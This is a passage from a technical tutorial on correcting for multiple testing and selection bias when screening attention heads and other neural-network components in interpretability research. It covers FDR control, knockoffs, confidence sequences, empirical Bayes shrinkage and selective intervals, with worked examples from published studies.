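### What belongs in the family

The family includes every test that could have supplied the reported result. If a researcher scores 1,024 heads at five token positions with two metrics and reports whichever combination looks best, the family has 10,240 tests.

A common mistake is to choose a layer by its results and then correct only for the heads in that layer. Suppose no head in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has any effect. A researcher picks the layer with the best head and applies a Bonferroni correction for its 32 heads, which gives a p-value threshold of 0.05/32. At least one head passes 80% of the time, because the researcher has in effect searched all 1,024 heads. If a researcher drops a template and reruns the screen, the tests from both versions also belong in the family of tests being corrected.

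Choices that cannot depend on the result don't enlarge the family of tests. A researcher may fix a layer based on earlier work, or exclude neurons that rarely activate, as long as the choice doesn't use the labels or measured effects. Testing on a confirmation set shrinks the family. If 24 heads are selected on the discovery set, the correction on the confirmation set covers only 24 tests. The smaller correction doesn't fully make up for having fewer prompts in each stage. With 200 prompts per stage, BH on the confirmation set finds about 13 of the real heads, compared with 20 when one screen uses all 400.

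Adding tests to the family affects Bonferroni and BH differently. Running ten times as many tests always divides Bonferroni's threshold by ten. In the running example with 400 prompts, Bonferroni then finds 8 real heads instead of 13. The effect on BH depends on the added tests. If they are all noise, BH finds 14 real heads instead of 20. If they have the same share of real effects as the original tests, BH's threshold barely changes.

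Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the FDR separately in several families also controls it overall, provided the families are large and none consists only of true null hypotheses. Transformer layers often fail the second condition, so pooling them and running BH once is safer. If 32 layers contain no effect and a researcher runs BH at 5% on each, 1.6 layers on average will produce discoveries, all of them false.

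*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of models trained on gene activity in individual cells, applies BH across a whole paper. Of 153 tests in 37 analyses, 95 were confirmatory and had p-values, and 63 of these passed at 5%. This is more open than correcting each analysis separately, since readers can see how many tests failed. But in such a mixed family, the many very strong results (one has p < 10⁻³⁰⁰) loosen the p-value cutoff for doubtful ones. With 63 discoveries, the cutoff is 63 × 0.05/95 = 0.033, so a doubtful result with p = 0.03 passes. A researcher could exploit this by adding tests whose outcome nobody doubts. If the doubtful result is the paper's main claim, it should also pass a family-wise correction.

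### How many shuffles a correction needs

With B shuffled runs, a permutation p-value cannot be below 1/(B + 1). If only one of 1,024 heads has an effect, BH at 5% requires that head's p-value to be at most 0.05/1,024, so B must be at least 20,479. Running that many shuffles is easy when the researcher has stored each head's effect on every prompt and only reverses signs. If every shuffle means retraining a probe for each head, the researcher must train about 21 million probes.

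Fewer shuffles are needed when several heads pass together. If 24 heads each score higher than all of their own shuffled scores, the limit at rank 24 is 24 × 0.05/1,024, and 853 shuffles are enough. But the number of such heads isn't known in advance, and a screen with 853 shuffles would miss a lone head, however strong its effect. The max-statistic can detect a lone head with a few hundred shuffles because it takes the highest score across all heads in each run.

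Another shortcut is to pool the shuffled scores of all the heads. With 200 shuffles, this gives 204,800 scores for comparison, but it assumes that every head has the same null distribution. The heads in Qwen-7B clearly had different ones, so pooling would give its noisiest heads p-values that are too low.

Random-set controls have the same limit. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares selected attention heads in vision-language models with random heads from the same layers, in 12 settings. With 20 random sets per setting, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. This is above Holm's first threshold of 0.05/12, or 0.0042, so no setting could have passed. Two settings had 250 random sets, and in both the selected heads beat all of them, so p = 1/251 = 0.0040, which just passes. These heads were more than 17 standard deviations above the average random set,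 so only the number of random sets limited the p-value. The other ten settings still had 20 sets each, so their failure to pass is not evidence that the heads have no effect.

If more runs would take too much compute, a researcher can combine weak results into a broader claim. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided the neurons of image classifiers into clusters and compared each cluster with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer, so the lowest possible p-value for a single cluster was 0.05. They combined the ranks of all the clusters in a network into one p-value with Fisher's method, which averages the logarithms of p-values, and applied BH to the results for whole networks. They found that clusters with unusually important neurons were more common than expected by chance, although the typical cluster was often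 no more important than a random set. Because the test applies to each network as a whole, it does not identify which clusters are responsible.

### Testing for a minimum effect

All the p-values so far come from tests of whether an effect is exactly zero. A component's effect rarely is, in a network whose parts all write to the same residual stream. If each of 1,024 heads restored 1% of the logit difference, BH would report about 975 of them in the earlier example with 10,000 prompts. None would be a false discovery, but the list would be useless for narrowing down the heads because it would include nearly all of them.

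*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows that ablating random heads does some damage. The study selected five of a model's 144 heads for a copying task. Ablating them on held-out prompts had a mean effect of 0.412 nats (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). Ablating random heads from the same layers had a mean effect of 0.051 nats, and 90% of the random draws had effects between 0.001 and 0.098. So about 95% of the draws did some damage, and with enough prompts most of their effects would differ significantly from zero.

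The remedy is to choose the smallest effect worth reporting and test whether the component exceeds it:

z = (score − minimum effect) / standard error

The p-value is the area under the normal curve above z. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that BH also works for hypotheses that cover a range of values, such as "the effect is at most 0.05 nats", so the researcher can apply BH directly to these p-values. If both helpful and harmful components matter, the researcher runs two tests, one for whether the effect is above the minimum and one for whether it is below the negative of the minimum, and doubles the smaller p-value.

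The researcher must fix the minimum before seeing the scores. One natural choice is the upper end of the range for matched random heads. In the study of copying heads, this would be about 0.1 nats, which the selected heads easily exceed. But damage above this minimum may be general rather than specific to copying. Subtracting the damage to an arithmetic task left 0.139 nats, which is within the range of −0.130 to 0.163 for random heads. The study calls its evidence for a copying-specific role "suggestive rather than conclusive". Setting a minimum for the difference in damage between the two tasks would test that role directly.

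Requiring a minimum effect makes the test harder to pass. In the running example with 400 prompts, a minimum of 0.05 nats reduces the number of heads that BH finds from 20 to 9, since the real heads are only three standard errors above the value under test. With 1,600 prompts, BH finds nearly all 24.

### Knockoffs for correlated features

BH judges each component by its own p-value. If one neuron carries information about the label and another merely fires at the same time, both will get low p-values. Neither is a false discovery, because both really are associated with the label, but a researcher may want only features that add something the others lack. Model-X knockoffs test for this. The method adds an artificial copy of every feature to the data and checks whether the original predicts the label better than its copy:

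1. Generate the copies without using the labels. They must have the same joint distribution as the originals, so that swapping any feature with its copy would leave the statistics of the whole dataset unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the originals and copies together.
3. Give each feature the statistic W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|.
4. Find the lowest threshold t at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and report the features with W ≥ t.

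If a feature adds nothing to the others, it is interchangeable with its copy, and W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. The 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee hold for small samples, but it also sets a minimum length for the list. At q = 0.1, the procedure reports either at least ten features or none.

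Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Generating the copies requires an estimate of how all the features correlate, which is unreliable when there are more features than sentences. Enkhbayar therefore tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768. To predict the labels, he used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. At a target FDR of 10%, the procedure kept 129 features, with a threshold of 0.158.

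The reduction to 512 features ignored the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it leaves out over 98% of the dictionary, including most rare features. The copies are a bigger problem. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the same means and approximately the same correlations as the originals. But sparse-autoencoder features are exactly zero on many inputs (one of the ten strongest discoveries was active on only 5% of sentences), and a normally distributed copy almost never is. Swapping features with their copies would therefore change the statistics of the dataset, which violates the requirement in step 1. Knockoffs can guarantee the FDR without assuming normality only if the copies have the right distribution. These copies don't, so the paper's claim that its guarantee is free of such assumptions doesn't hold, and the true FDR may be above or below 10%.

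The paper's other results do not settle the matter. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to train it. Enkhbayar also reports that the selected features have a mean W 5.4 times the mean absolute W of the rest, and calls a ratio of 2 to 3 the usual mark of a meaningful signal. But the features were selected by W, and selecting the top quarter of pure normal noise in the same way already gives a ratio of 2.0. The paper concludes that the other 75% of the tested features are noise, but a feature can also go unselected because its effect is too weak to detect or because another feature carries the same information.

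A researcher could test the procedure by keeping the real activations and generating artificial labels from, say, 50 known features. The other features then add no information about the labels beyond those 50, so selecting any of them is a false discovery. The proportion of discoveries that are false, averaged over many sets of artificial labels, is the true FDR for data of that kind.

### Corrections for screens that stop early

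The rules above assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. But researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when a head looks convincing. If a researcher tests a head with no effect after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as a two-sided p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false discovery is about 19%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces ordinary confidence intervals with confidence sequences. These are intervals for every sample size that all contain the true value at once with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so the researcher may look at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest kind applies to scores between 0 and 1:

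half-width after n prompts = √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The δₙ are the error probabilities for each sample size, and they add up to δ. Allowing the experimenter to stop at any sample size makes the interval wide, with a half-width of 0.070 after 2,000 prompts for δ = 0.05. A second kind of interval adapts to the variance of the scores. Its half-width was only about 0.005 when Asiaee measured circuits in GPT-2 small that restore about 96% of the logit difference in indirect object identification.

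Confidence sequences can also test whether an effect reaches a chosen minimum. The researcher stops sampling and certifies the effect once the lower limit reaches that minimum. For a circuit of 13 heads, Asiaee certified a recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 prompts with the adaptive intervals and 1,875 with the simple ones.

These guarantees cover one component or circuit chosen beforehand. For a scan of K candidates, Asiaee lists three options:

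- Bonferroni: give each candidate an error probability of δ/K. For 1,024 heads and 2,000 prompts, this widens the simple interval only from 0.070 to 0.081, and about 40% more prompts would restore the original width.
- Peeling: stop sampling candidates that are clearly worse than the rest. This saves compute, but a head can survive through early luck, so the intervals still need a correction such as δ/K.
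- FDR control that remains valid under early stopping, using a method by Wang and Ramdas based on e-values.

An e-value is like the capital of a gambler betting against the null hypothesis. The capital starts at 1 and changes after each prompt according to the result. If the null hypothesis is true, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. To control the FDR, the researcher sorts the m components from largest to smallest capital, finds the largest i for which the i-th capital is at least m/(i × q), and reports the first i components. With 1,024 heads and q = 0.05, a single discovery needs a capital of 20,480, while 24 discoveries need about 853 each. Unlike BH, this rule needs no extra divisor when the scores depend on each other in unknown ways.

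Asiaee leaves the e-value method for future work. The GPT-2 experiments measure circuits of 3 to 13 heads, so they don't show how well any of the three options works in a scan of single heads. Asiaee recommends that researchers who make no correction state that their intervals were computed after selection and are optimistic.

In a scan of single heads, the score itself could also produce false discoveries. To keep it between 0 and 1, Asiaee sets negative patching effects to 0 and effects above 1 to 1. This matters little for the average of a circuit that restores nearly everything. But if a head has no effect on average and its effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, setting the negative values to 0 gives it a mean score of 0.12. With enough prompts, a test against zero would certify that head. The researcher should instead rescale the full range of effects, including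 negative ones, to lie between 0 and 1, and compare the result with the minimum effect rescaled the same way.

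## Correcting effect sizes when no prompts were held back

Researchers who ranked the components on every available prompt can't measure the winners on fresh ones, and nor can readers who have only a published table of scores. Both groups can still estimate how much of a high score is luck. Some methods use the scores of all the components to estimate the distribution of true effects. Others assume nothing about that distribution and put a wider interval around each selected score. Nearly all these methods need the standard error of the scores.

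In the running example, 24 of 1,024 heads have a true effect of 0.2 nats and the rest have none. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.1 nats, and the 24 highest-scoring heads have a mean score of 0.27 but a mean true effect of 0.08. The highest-scoring head typically scores about 0.39 and the second about 0.35.

### Linear shrinkage from one set of scores

The linear formula multiplies a score's distance from the mean by the reliability, r. A researcher with two sets of prompts can estimate r from the correlation between them. With one set, the spread of all the scores can serve instead, because it combines true differences with noise:

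τ² ≈ variance of all scores − SE²

r ≈ 1 − SE² / variance of all scores

This is an example of empirical Bayes, the practice of estimating the distribution of true effects from the same scores that need correcting.

The 1,024 scores in the example have a variance of about 0.0109, and noise accounts for 0.0100 of it. That makes r about 0.08 and reduces the mean of the top 24 from 0.27 to 0.03, well below the true mean of 0.08. The formula still overcorrects when there are more prompts. With 400 prompts, it gives 0.06 for a list whose true mean is 0.18.

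The formula fails because it assumes normally distributed true effects. It applies the same r to every head, and r is low because 1,000 of the heads have no effect. It shrinks the top head's score from 0.39 to 0.04, with a 95% interval of −0.02 to 0.09, although that head very probably has a true effect of 0.2. Over all 1,024 heads, shrinkage still cuts the mean squared error by more than 90%, but replacing every score with zero would do almost as well.

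Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found the same weakness in a ranking of US neighbourhoods by the later incomes of children who grow up there. In simulations based on data for the 50 largest commuting zones, intervals that assumed a normal distribution of true effects contained the truth 1% of the time in one zone and over 80% in others. The intervals contained the truth less often, on average, in zones where the normal distribution fitted badly.

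The estimate of r is also noisy. In repeated screens like the example, it would typically fall between 0.04 and 0.12. Correlated noise that moves all the heads together causes a further error. It adds to each head's standard error but not to the spread between heads, so subtracting the full SE² makes the estimate of τ² too small or even negative. A researcher who has the effects on each prompt can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average over all heads before computing the standard error.

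### Tweedie's formula

Tweedie's formula does not require normal true effects. If f is the density of all the scores, which is roughly a smoothed histogram, then

expected true effect = score + SE² × slope of ln f at that score

With normal noise, f is a bell curve averaged over all possible true effects. Its derivative is f × (expected true effect − score) / SE², and rearranging this proves the formula. Du and Hu (2019), in *An Empirical Bayes Method for Chi-Squared Data*, trace the formula to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins and note that its main advantage is that both f and its slope can be estimated directly from the data.

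The density f falls among high scores, so the correction is downward. If no head had any effect, the slope of ln f would be −score/SE² and the corrected value would be zero. In the example, ln f falls at a rate of 18.6 per nat at a score of 0.27. Multiplying this rate by SE² = 0.01 gives a correction of 0.186. Subtracting that from the score gives an expected true effect of 0.08, which is correct.

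The slope is hard to estimate where there are few heads. On average, about 15 heads score between 0.22 and 0.27, and about 6 score between 0.27 and 0.32. These counts give a slope of ln(6/15)/0.05, or −18.3, and a corrected value of 0.09. If chance moved two heads from the lower range to the upper, the counts would be 13 and 8 and the corrected value would be 0.17. If chance moved two heads the other way, the counts would be 17 and 4 and the corrected value would be −0.02.

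Researchers usually fit a smooth curve to the whole histogram instead. This makes the slope estimate less noisy, but the result then depends on the type of curve. If they fit a parabola to ln f, the fitted density is normal, and Tweedie's formula becomes linear shrinkage again.

The version above also assumes normal noise with the same known standard error for every head. *Revisiting Empirical Bayes Methods and Applications to Special Types of Data* (2021) gives the general version for exponential families, which include the normal and Poisson distributions, and shows that the variance of the true effect at each score can also be calculated from the density. If heads are ranked by squared effects, the squared normal scores follow a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which is not in that class. Du and Hu derived a separate formula for that case.

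### A two-group model

*Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) lists another family of corrections, designed for cases where most true effects are zero. The simplest model has two groups. A share π of the heads has a true effect of δ, and the rest have none. If f₁ and f₀ are the densities of scores in the two groups, then

P(real | score) = π f₁ / (π f₁ + (1 − π) f₀)

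expected true effect = P(real | score) × δ

With the correct values of π = 24/1,024 and δ = 0.2, the model treats high and moderate scores very differently:

| Score (nats) | Chance that the head is real | Two-group estimate | Linear estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.22 | 21% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.27 | 42% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.35 | 78% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.39 | 89% | 0.18 | 0.04 |

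Averaged over the top 24 heads, the two-group estimate is 0.08, the same as the true mean.

A researcher has to estimate π and δ, usually by finding the values that make the observed scores most probable. In the example, the standard error would be about 16 for the number of real heads and 0.06 nats for their effect. These two errors largely offset each other, so the corrected mean is much more certain than the number of real heads. Fits with 40 real heads of 0.15 nats and with 13 real heads of 0.25 nats would both describe the scores almost as well as the true values do, and the corrected mean of the top 24 would be 0.07 and 0.09 nats, respectively.

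A wrong standard error does more harm. If the researcher uses 0.10 and the correct value is 0.11, about 23 ineffective heads will score above 0.22 instead of the expected 14, and the model will tend to classify the extra ones as effective. When most components have no effect, the researcher can check the standard error against the width of the histogram's central peak. Small effects among the "ineffective" heads also widen the peak, but the wider value is better to use when looking for large effects.

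Real effects also vary in size. If the real heads' effects are normally distributed around zero, the researcher replaces δ with the linear estimate for those heads alone, so the low reliability of the other 1,000 heads no longer affects the estimate.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap keeps the bias

Researchers often put error bars on the selected heads by bootstrapping the prompts while keeping the same 24 heads. In the example, the interval is again about 0.23 to 0.31 and misses the true mean. The resampled means are centred on 0.27 because the resamples come from the same prompts that happened to favour these heads. The bootstrap estimates how much the mean would vary if the list had been fixed in advance, so it cannot reveal the luck involved in choosing the list.

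A better version repeats the selection in each resample, ranking all 1,024 heads and taking a new top 24. The bias estimate is the mean score of these heads in the resample minus their mean score on the original prompts. In the example, this difference averages 0.15, so the corrected mean is 0.12. The correction removes about four-fifths of the bias. Some remains because the method uses the original scores in place of the true effects. The original scores are more spread out, so noise affects the resampled rankings less than it affected the original one.

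Berman and colleagues found that bootstrap corrections often had low mean squared error when the options differed moderately, but the results depended on tuning parameters. They also cite a proof that standard resampling is unreliable when the best options are exactly tied, however large the sample. This could be a problem in a component screen, where most of the components may be tied at zero.

### Conditional and hybrid intervals

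Andrews and colleagues correct for selection without assuming anything about the distribution of true effects. Their conditional method asks which true effects are compatible with the best head's score, given that it had to beat the runner-up to be selected. If its score is x, the runner-up's score is l and its true effect is μ, then x comes from a normal distribution with everything below l cut off. The share of that distribution below x is

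F(μ) = [Φ((x − μ)/SE) − Φ((l − μ)/SE)] / [1 − Φ((l − μ)/SE)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 95% interval contains every μ for which F(μ) is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The μ at which F(μ) is 50% is a median-unbiased estimate, meaning that it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

With x = 0.39 and l = 0.35, the estimate is 0.24 nats and the interval runs from −0.54 to 0.56. The interval extends so far down because a head with a very low true effect would rarely come first, and when it did, it would win by a narrow margin like this one. If the best head had scored 0.60 instead, the interval would be 0.39 to 0.80, almost the same as the ordinary interval. Narrow margins are common enough that the expected width of these intervals is infinite.

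For a top-k list, the 25th score replaces the runner-up's. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to whole league tables, where the lowest scores are biased downward. In the example, a head with a score of 0.27 gets a conditional estimate of 0.16. That is twice the average true effect of heads with that score, because the method treats each head separately and doesn't use the fact that most heads have no effect.

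The hybrid method limits the width of the conditional interval. It starts with a simultaneous interval, which is wide enough to cover all 1,024 heads at once. A 95% simultaneous interval extends 4.06 standard errors on each side. The hybrid method uses a wider 99.5% interval, which takes up 0.5 points of the permitted 5% error. It then computes the conditional interval on the assumption that the true effect lies inside the simultaneous one. For the best head in the example, the hybrid interval is −0.06 to 0.57.

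In the neighbourhood data, ordinary intervals averaged 1.13 percentile points of income wide, hybrid intervals 3.58 and conditional intervals 21.46. The estimated gain from living in the top neighbourhoods fell from 12.25 points to 10.27 with the hybrid method and 8.19 with the conditional one. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method unless a researcher specifically needs a conditional guarantee. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid intervals wider than necessary in their own simulations.

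### The zoom correction and false-coverage intervals

Zrnic and Fithian start from simultaneous intervals and narrow them by discounting candidates too far behind to have won. For a top-k list, their zoom correction has a simple version that puts r standard errors on each side of every selected score, where r solves

0.05 = sum over all components of S(max(r, (gap − r)/3))

S(r) is the probability that noise exceeds r standard errors in either direction, and the gap is the distance from a component's score up to the k-th highest score, also in standard errors. A component counts in full unless its gap is more than 4r.

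In the example, the lowest of the 1,024 heads is only about 5.4 standard errors below the 24th, which is less than 4r (about 16). Every head therefore counts in full, and the result is the same as a Bonferroni correction, ±4.06 standard errors. With 10,000 prompts, the real heads would be about 20 standard errors above the others, and the radius would fall to 3.1, as if there had been only 24 candidates. In Zrnic and Fithian's simulations with up to 1,000 candidates, the zoom correction gave intervals about as narrow as the hybrid method's, and narrower with many candidates. However, at most nine candidates competed for first place in those simulations and the others were far behind, unlike in most screens of heads. One advantage for such screens is that this version of the method holds for any dependence between the scores.

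False-coverage intervals have a weaker guarantee. Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed them in 2005 as a counterpart to the false discovery rate. Among the intervals reported for selected components, the expected share that miss the true effect is at most q. The researcher gives each of the k selected components an ordinary interval at a stricter level:

confidence level = 1 − k × q / m

With k = 24, m = 1,024 and q = 0.05, the confidence level is 99.88% and each interval extends 3.25 standard errors, or 0.32 nats, on either side of the score. On average, 0.6 of the 24 intervals miss the true effect, compared with about 14 of the ordinary intervals. The guarantee requires the scores to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways. The intervals are still centred on the inflated scores, so their midpoints are not corrected estimates.

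The table compares 95% intervals for the best head in the example, with a score of 0.39.

| Interval | Range (nats) | What the 95% refers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.19 to 0.59 | A head chosen in advance |
| False-coverage | 0.07 to 0.71 | The average share of the 24 intervals that contain the truth |
| Hybrid | −0.06 to 0.57 | The winner, averaged over whichever head wins |
| Simultaneous (here also zoom) | −0.02 to 0.80 | All 1,024 heads at once |
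| Conditional | −0.54 to 0.56 | The cases in which this particular head wins |

Statisticians disagree about which guarantee a researcher should want. *Inference conditional on selection*, by Neufeld, Perry and Witten, argues for the conditional guarantee. In one of their simulations, a single candidate had a true effect of four standard errors and the others had none. Bonferroni intervals at the 90% level contained the winner's true effect 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. Researchers who pick the wrong head are therefore also more likely to be wrong about its effect. Neufeld and colleagues concede that the conditional guarantee can be too strict to leave any power. This happens when the top heads have similar estimated effects. The false-coverage guarantee seems sufficient for a list meant for follow-up work.

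### Power and assumptions compared with splitting

Splitting the prompts requires only that they are independent, and it works even if the researcher picks heads by eye. The conditional method requires an explicit selection rule and normally distributed scores with a known standard error, but it lets the researcher use all the data to select heads. Andrews and colleagues estimated that selecting a site using half the data from a job-training trial, instead of all of it, would lower the average true effect of the selected site by more than a quarter.

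Neufeld and colleagues compared the approaches on simulated data where the task was to find groups with different averages. Conditional inference made the best selections but gave extremely wide intervals when the signal was weak. When the signal was strong, its typical interval was narrower than those from splitting, whose width doesn't depend on signal strength. Data carving is a compromise that selects on part of the data and then uses all of it for the interval, conditional on the selection. It is always more powerful than splitting, but little ready-made software exists for it. Adding a little random noise before selecting and then conditioning on the selection avoids the extremely wide intervals.

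Splitting is impossible when only one score per component survives, but data thinning can imitate it. For an even division, the researcher draws a random number for each head from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation SE, and computes

selection score = score + random number

measurement score = score − random number

If the noise is normal and the standard error is correct, the two scores are independent and each is as noisy as a score from half the prompts. In the example, the top 24 heads by selection score include about 6 real ones instead of 10. The mean measurement score of these 24 heads is an unbiased estimate of their true mean of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03. The estimate applies to this poorer list, not to the original top 24, and another random draw would give a different list.

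Thinning requires an accurate standard error. If the true value is 0.11 and the researcher uses 0.10, about 10% of the inflation remains. If the noise is correlated between heads, the random numbers must have the same correlations. Neufeld and colleagues tested thinning on gene-activity data from cells of a single type, which should contain few real differences. Wrongly assuming a Poisson distribution still gave too many low p-values, though far fewer than using the same data twice.

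A researcher who has stored every head's effect on every prompt can cross-fit instead of thinning, which requires weaker assumptions. The two-group model is better for estimating the effect of the list selected using all the prompts, provided that its assumption of many zero effects and a few large ones is roughly right.

### Judging a published table

Andrews and colleagues reanalysed a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. The San Jose site had raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the others had achieved little. When the US government funded copies of the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, earnings there fell by $1,135 on average. The winner's curse was an obvious possible explanation for the difference between San Jose's result and those of the new sites.

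The original report gave significance levels but no standard errors, so Andrews and colleagues reconstructed the standard errors from other published results. The conditional and hybrid corrections changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because that site was so far ahead of the rest. They also calculated that the standard errors would have to be at least 1.72 times as large for the two trials to agree, but San Jose could not then have reached the 1% significance level that the report gave it. They concluded that the programme's effects probably differed between the two trials.

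A reader can treat an interpretability paper the same way. Suppose it reports the number of components, the number of prompts, k and the top scores. For probe accuracy, the standard error follows from the number of prompts. For patching or ablation, an error bar or p-value for any single head gives a rough value for all of them. The reader can then limit the overstatement. Whatever the true effects are, the noise in the selected scores cannot average more than the k largest noise values. For independent normal noise, this gives

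largest expected overstatement of the top-k mean = SE × φ(z) × m / k

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability k/m. The limit is 2.67 standard errors for the top 1% of components, 2.36 for 24 of 1,024 and 1.75 for the top 10%. In the example, it is 0.24 nats, so the true mean of the top 24 is probably at least 0.03. The lowest score on the list also limits the number of false heads. Here it is 2.2 standard errors above zero, so about 14 of the 24 could be false.

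If a paper reports no standard errors, the reader can still work out how noisy the effects would have to be for chance alone to produce the whole list. Pure noise would give the top 24 a mean of 2.36 standard errors. A reported mean of 0.27 nats would then imply a standard error of 0.114, which with 100 prompts means a standard deviation of 1.14 nats between prompts. If other work on the same task finds that much variation, the table is no evidence that any head matters. The reader can also check the ratio of the best score to the 24th, which doesn't depend on knowing the standard error. Pure noise gives a ratio of about 1.6, give or take 0.2, so the example's ratio of 1.8 is unremarkable. A ratio of 5 would be very hard to explain by chance unless the best head was much noisier than the others.

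The table cannot reveal how many other analyses the researchers tried. If they reported the best of ten combinations of metric and token position, the best score expected from independent noise rises from 3.25 to 3.9 standard errors. A reader should therefore ask the authors for:

- the scores of all the components, or at least a histogram
- the standard error of each score, and how many independent templates or source questions the prompts came from
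- the correlation between scores from two halves of the prompts
- how they chose k, the layer and the metric, and what else they tried.

A file with every head's effect on every prompt would supply most of this. For 1,024 heads and 100 prompts, the file would hold 102,400 numbers, and readers could use it to repeat the selection on any subset of the prompts.

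## How much of the effect remains on fresh prompts

Shrinkage and similar corrections estimate how much of a high score is luck. Measuring the selected components again on fresh prompts shows it directly, and the result can be expressed as retention:

retention = effect on the confirmation set / effect on the discovery set

If true effects are normally distributed around zero, average retention equals the reliability of the discovery scores. Retention can be much higher than reliability if only a few components have effects. In the running example with 100 prompts, the top 24 heads retain 31% of their mean score, although the reliability is 0.08.

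No field-wide replication rate exists for selected components. Many papers report the effect on only the discovery prompts or only fresh prompts, and those that report both use different kinds of score. In the cases below, the effect on fresh prompts ranges from less than half of the discovery value to nearly all of it.

### Demographic groups in Mistral-7B

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests whether a language model's internal representation of demographic groups matches how those groups answer surveys. It covers 169 groups defined by pairs of attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18–29 and Democrat. The survey distance between two groups measures how differently they answered questions from the Pew Research Center. To measure the model distance, Robbani gave Mistral-7B a short description of each group in four wordings and compared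 the resulting activations. A component's score is the rank correlation between the survey distances and the model distances. A score of 1 would mean that both distances rank the pairs of groups in the same order.

Robbani computed this score at 1,089 locations: 1,024 attention heads, 33 points in the residual stream, and the outputs of 32 MLP blocks. The best head scored higher than the best point in the residual stream for all six pairs of attributes, so the discovery value in the table is the highest of 1,024 scores.

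The table also gives two held-out values. For the new wording, Robbani chose the best head on three wordings and scored it on the fourth. For the new groups, Robbani chose the best head on a random half of the groups, scored it on the other half, and took the median score over 200 random splits. The last column is the average score of all heads.

| Attributes | Discovery | New wording | New groups | Retention | Average head |
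| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 80–85% | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 85–93% | 0.48 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 83–87% | 0.20 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 67–85% | 0.22 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 60–82% | 0.22 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 47–71% | 0.13 |

The weakest correlations fell by 0.13 to 0.24 and the strongest by 0.11 to 0.15, so the weakest, with a score of 0.45, lost a much larger share. The retention figures for race are also slightly too high, because the held-out values omit five or six groups with missing data. Without those groups, the discovery value for race and religion is 0.49, and retention is 43–65%.

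A selected head can retain most of its discovery value without being special. For education and income, a head picked at random would score 0.48 on average, which is already most of the discovery value. The best head's lead over the average head is more informative. For education and income, this lead fell from about 0.2 to between 0.1 and 0.15, so between half and three-quarters of it remained. The share that remained was 75–80% for religion and party, and 24–59% for race and religion.

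Robbani also ran a max-statistic test with 2,000 shuffles of the group labels. The threshold, the 95th percentile of the maxima from these shuffles, was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the attributes. All six discovery values exceeded their own thresholds, with the weakest evidence for race and religion (p = 0.0155). The held-out score of 0.21 for race and religion should be compared with zero, because a head chosen by luck would score about zero on average on new groups. The score is below all of the thresholds, but they apply to the maximum over many heads, so this is not evidence against it.

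A new wording is a weaker test because it describes the same groups. If a head's distances match the survey distances for those groups by chance, they will probably match again when the wording changes. Robbani repeated the analysis on another model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The best head for race and religion scored 0.29 on a held-out wording, even though shuffling the labels often produced a discovery score as high as that head's (p = 0.15).

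Both held-out values can also be too low. The new-wording score uses only one wording, so it is noisier than the discovery score, which averages a head's output over four. Choosing a head on half the groups also tends to pick a worse head than choosing it on all of them. The held-out values depend on details of the procedure too. For example, ranking heads by their mean over three wordings gives a held-out value for age and party of 0.52 instead of 0.59.

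Robbani reported results on held-out wordings for Qwen3-8B-Base and two versions of it that other researchers had trained further to simulate people. Together with the 0.52 version for Mistral-7B, this gives 24 retention figures, from 51% to 98%, with a median of 73%. The link between strength and retention is weaker here. The highest discovery value, 0.78 for age and party in Qwen3-8B-Base, kept only 63%, while religion and party kept 97% or 98% in all three Qwen models. The 24 figures are far from independent because they come from the same groups and surveys.

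All these scores are read-out correlations, not ablation effects. Head 16 in layer 11 had a significant correlation for all six pairs of attributes. For three of the pairs, Robbani copied the head's output from one group's prompt into another's. This did not significantly move the model's answers toward the other group's real opinions for any of the three.

The correlations can also come from similar wording. Phrases for similar levels of education or income use similar words, and word similarity alone correlates at 0.64 with the survey distances for that pair. Controlling for it lowers the correlation of the head in layer 11 from 0.67 to 0.35. Testing on held-out groups does not remove this problem, because their descriptions use the same kinds of words.

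### Copying heads in GPT-2 small

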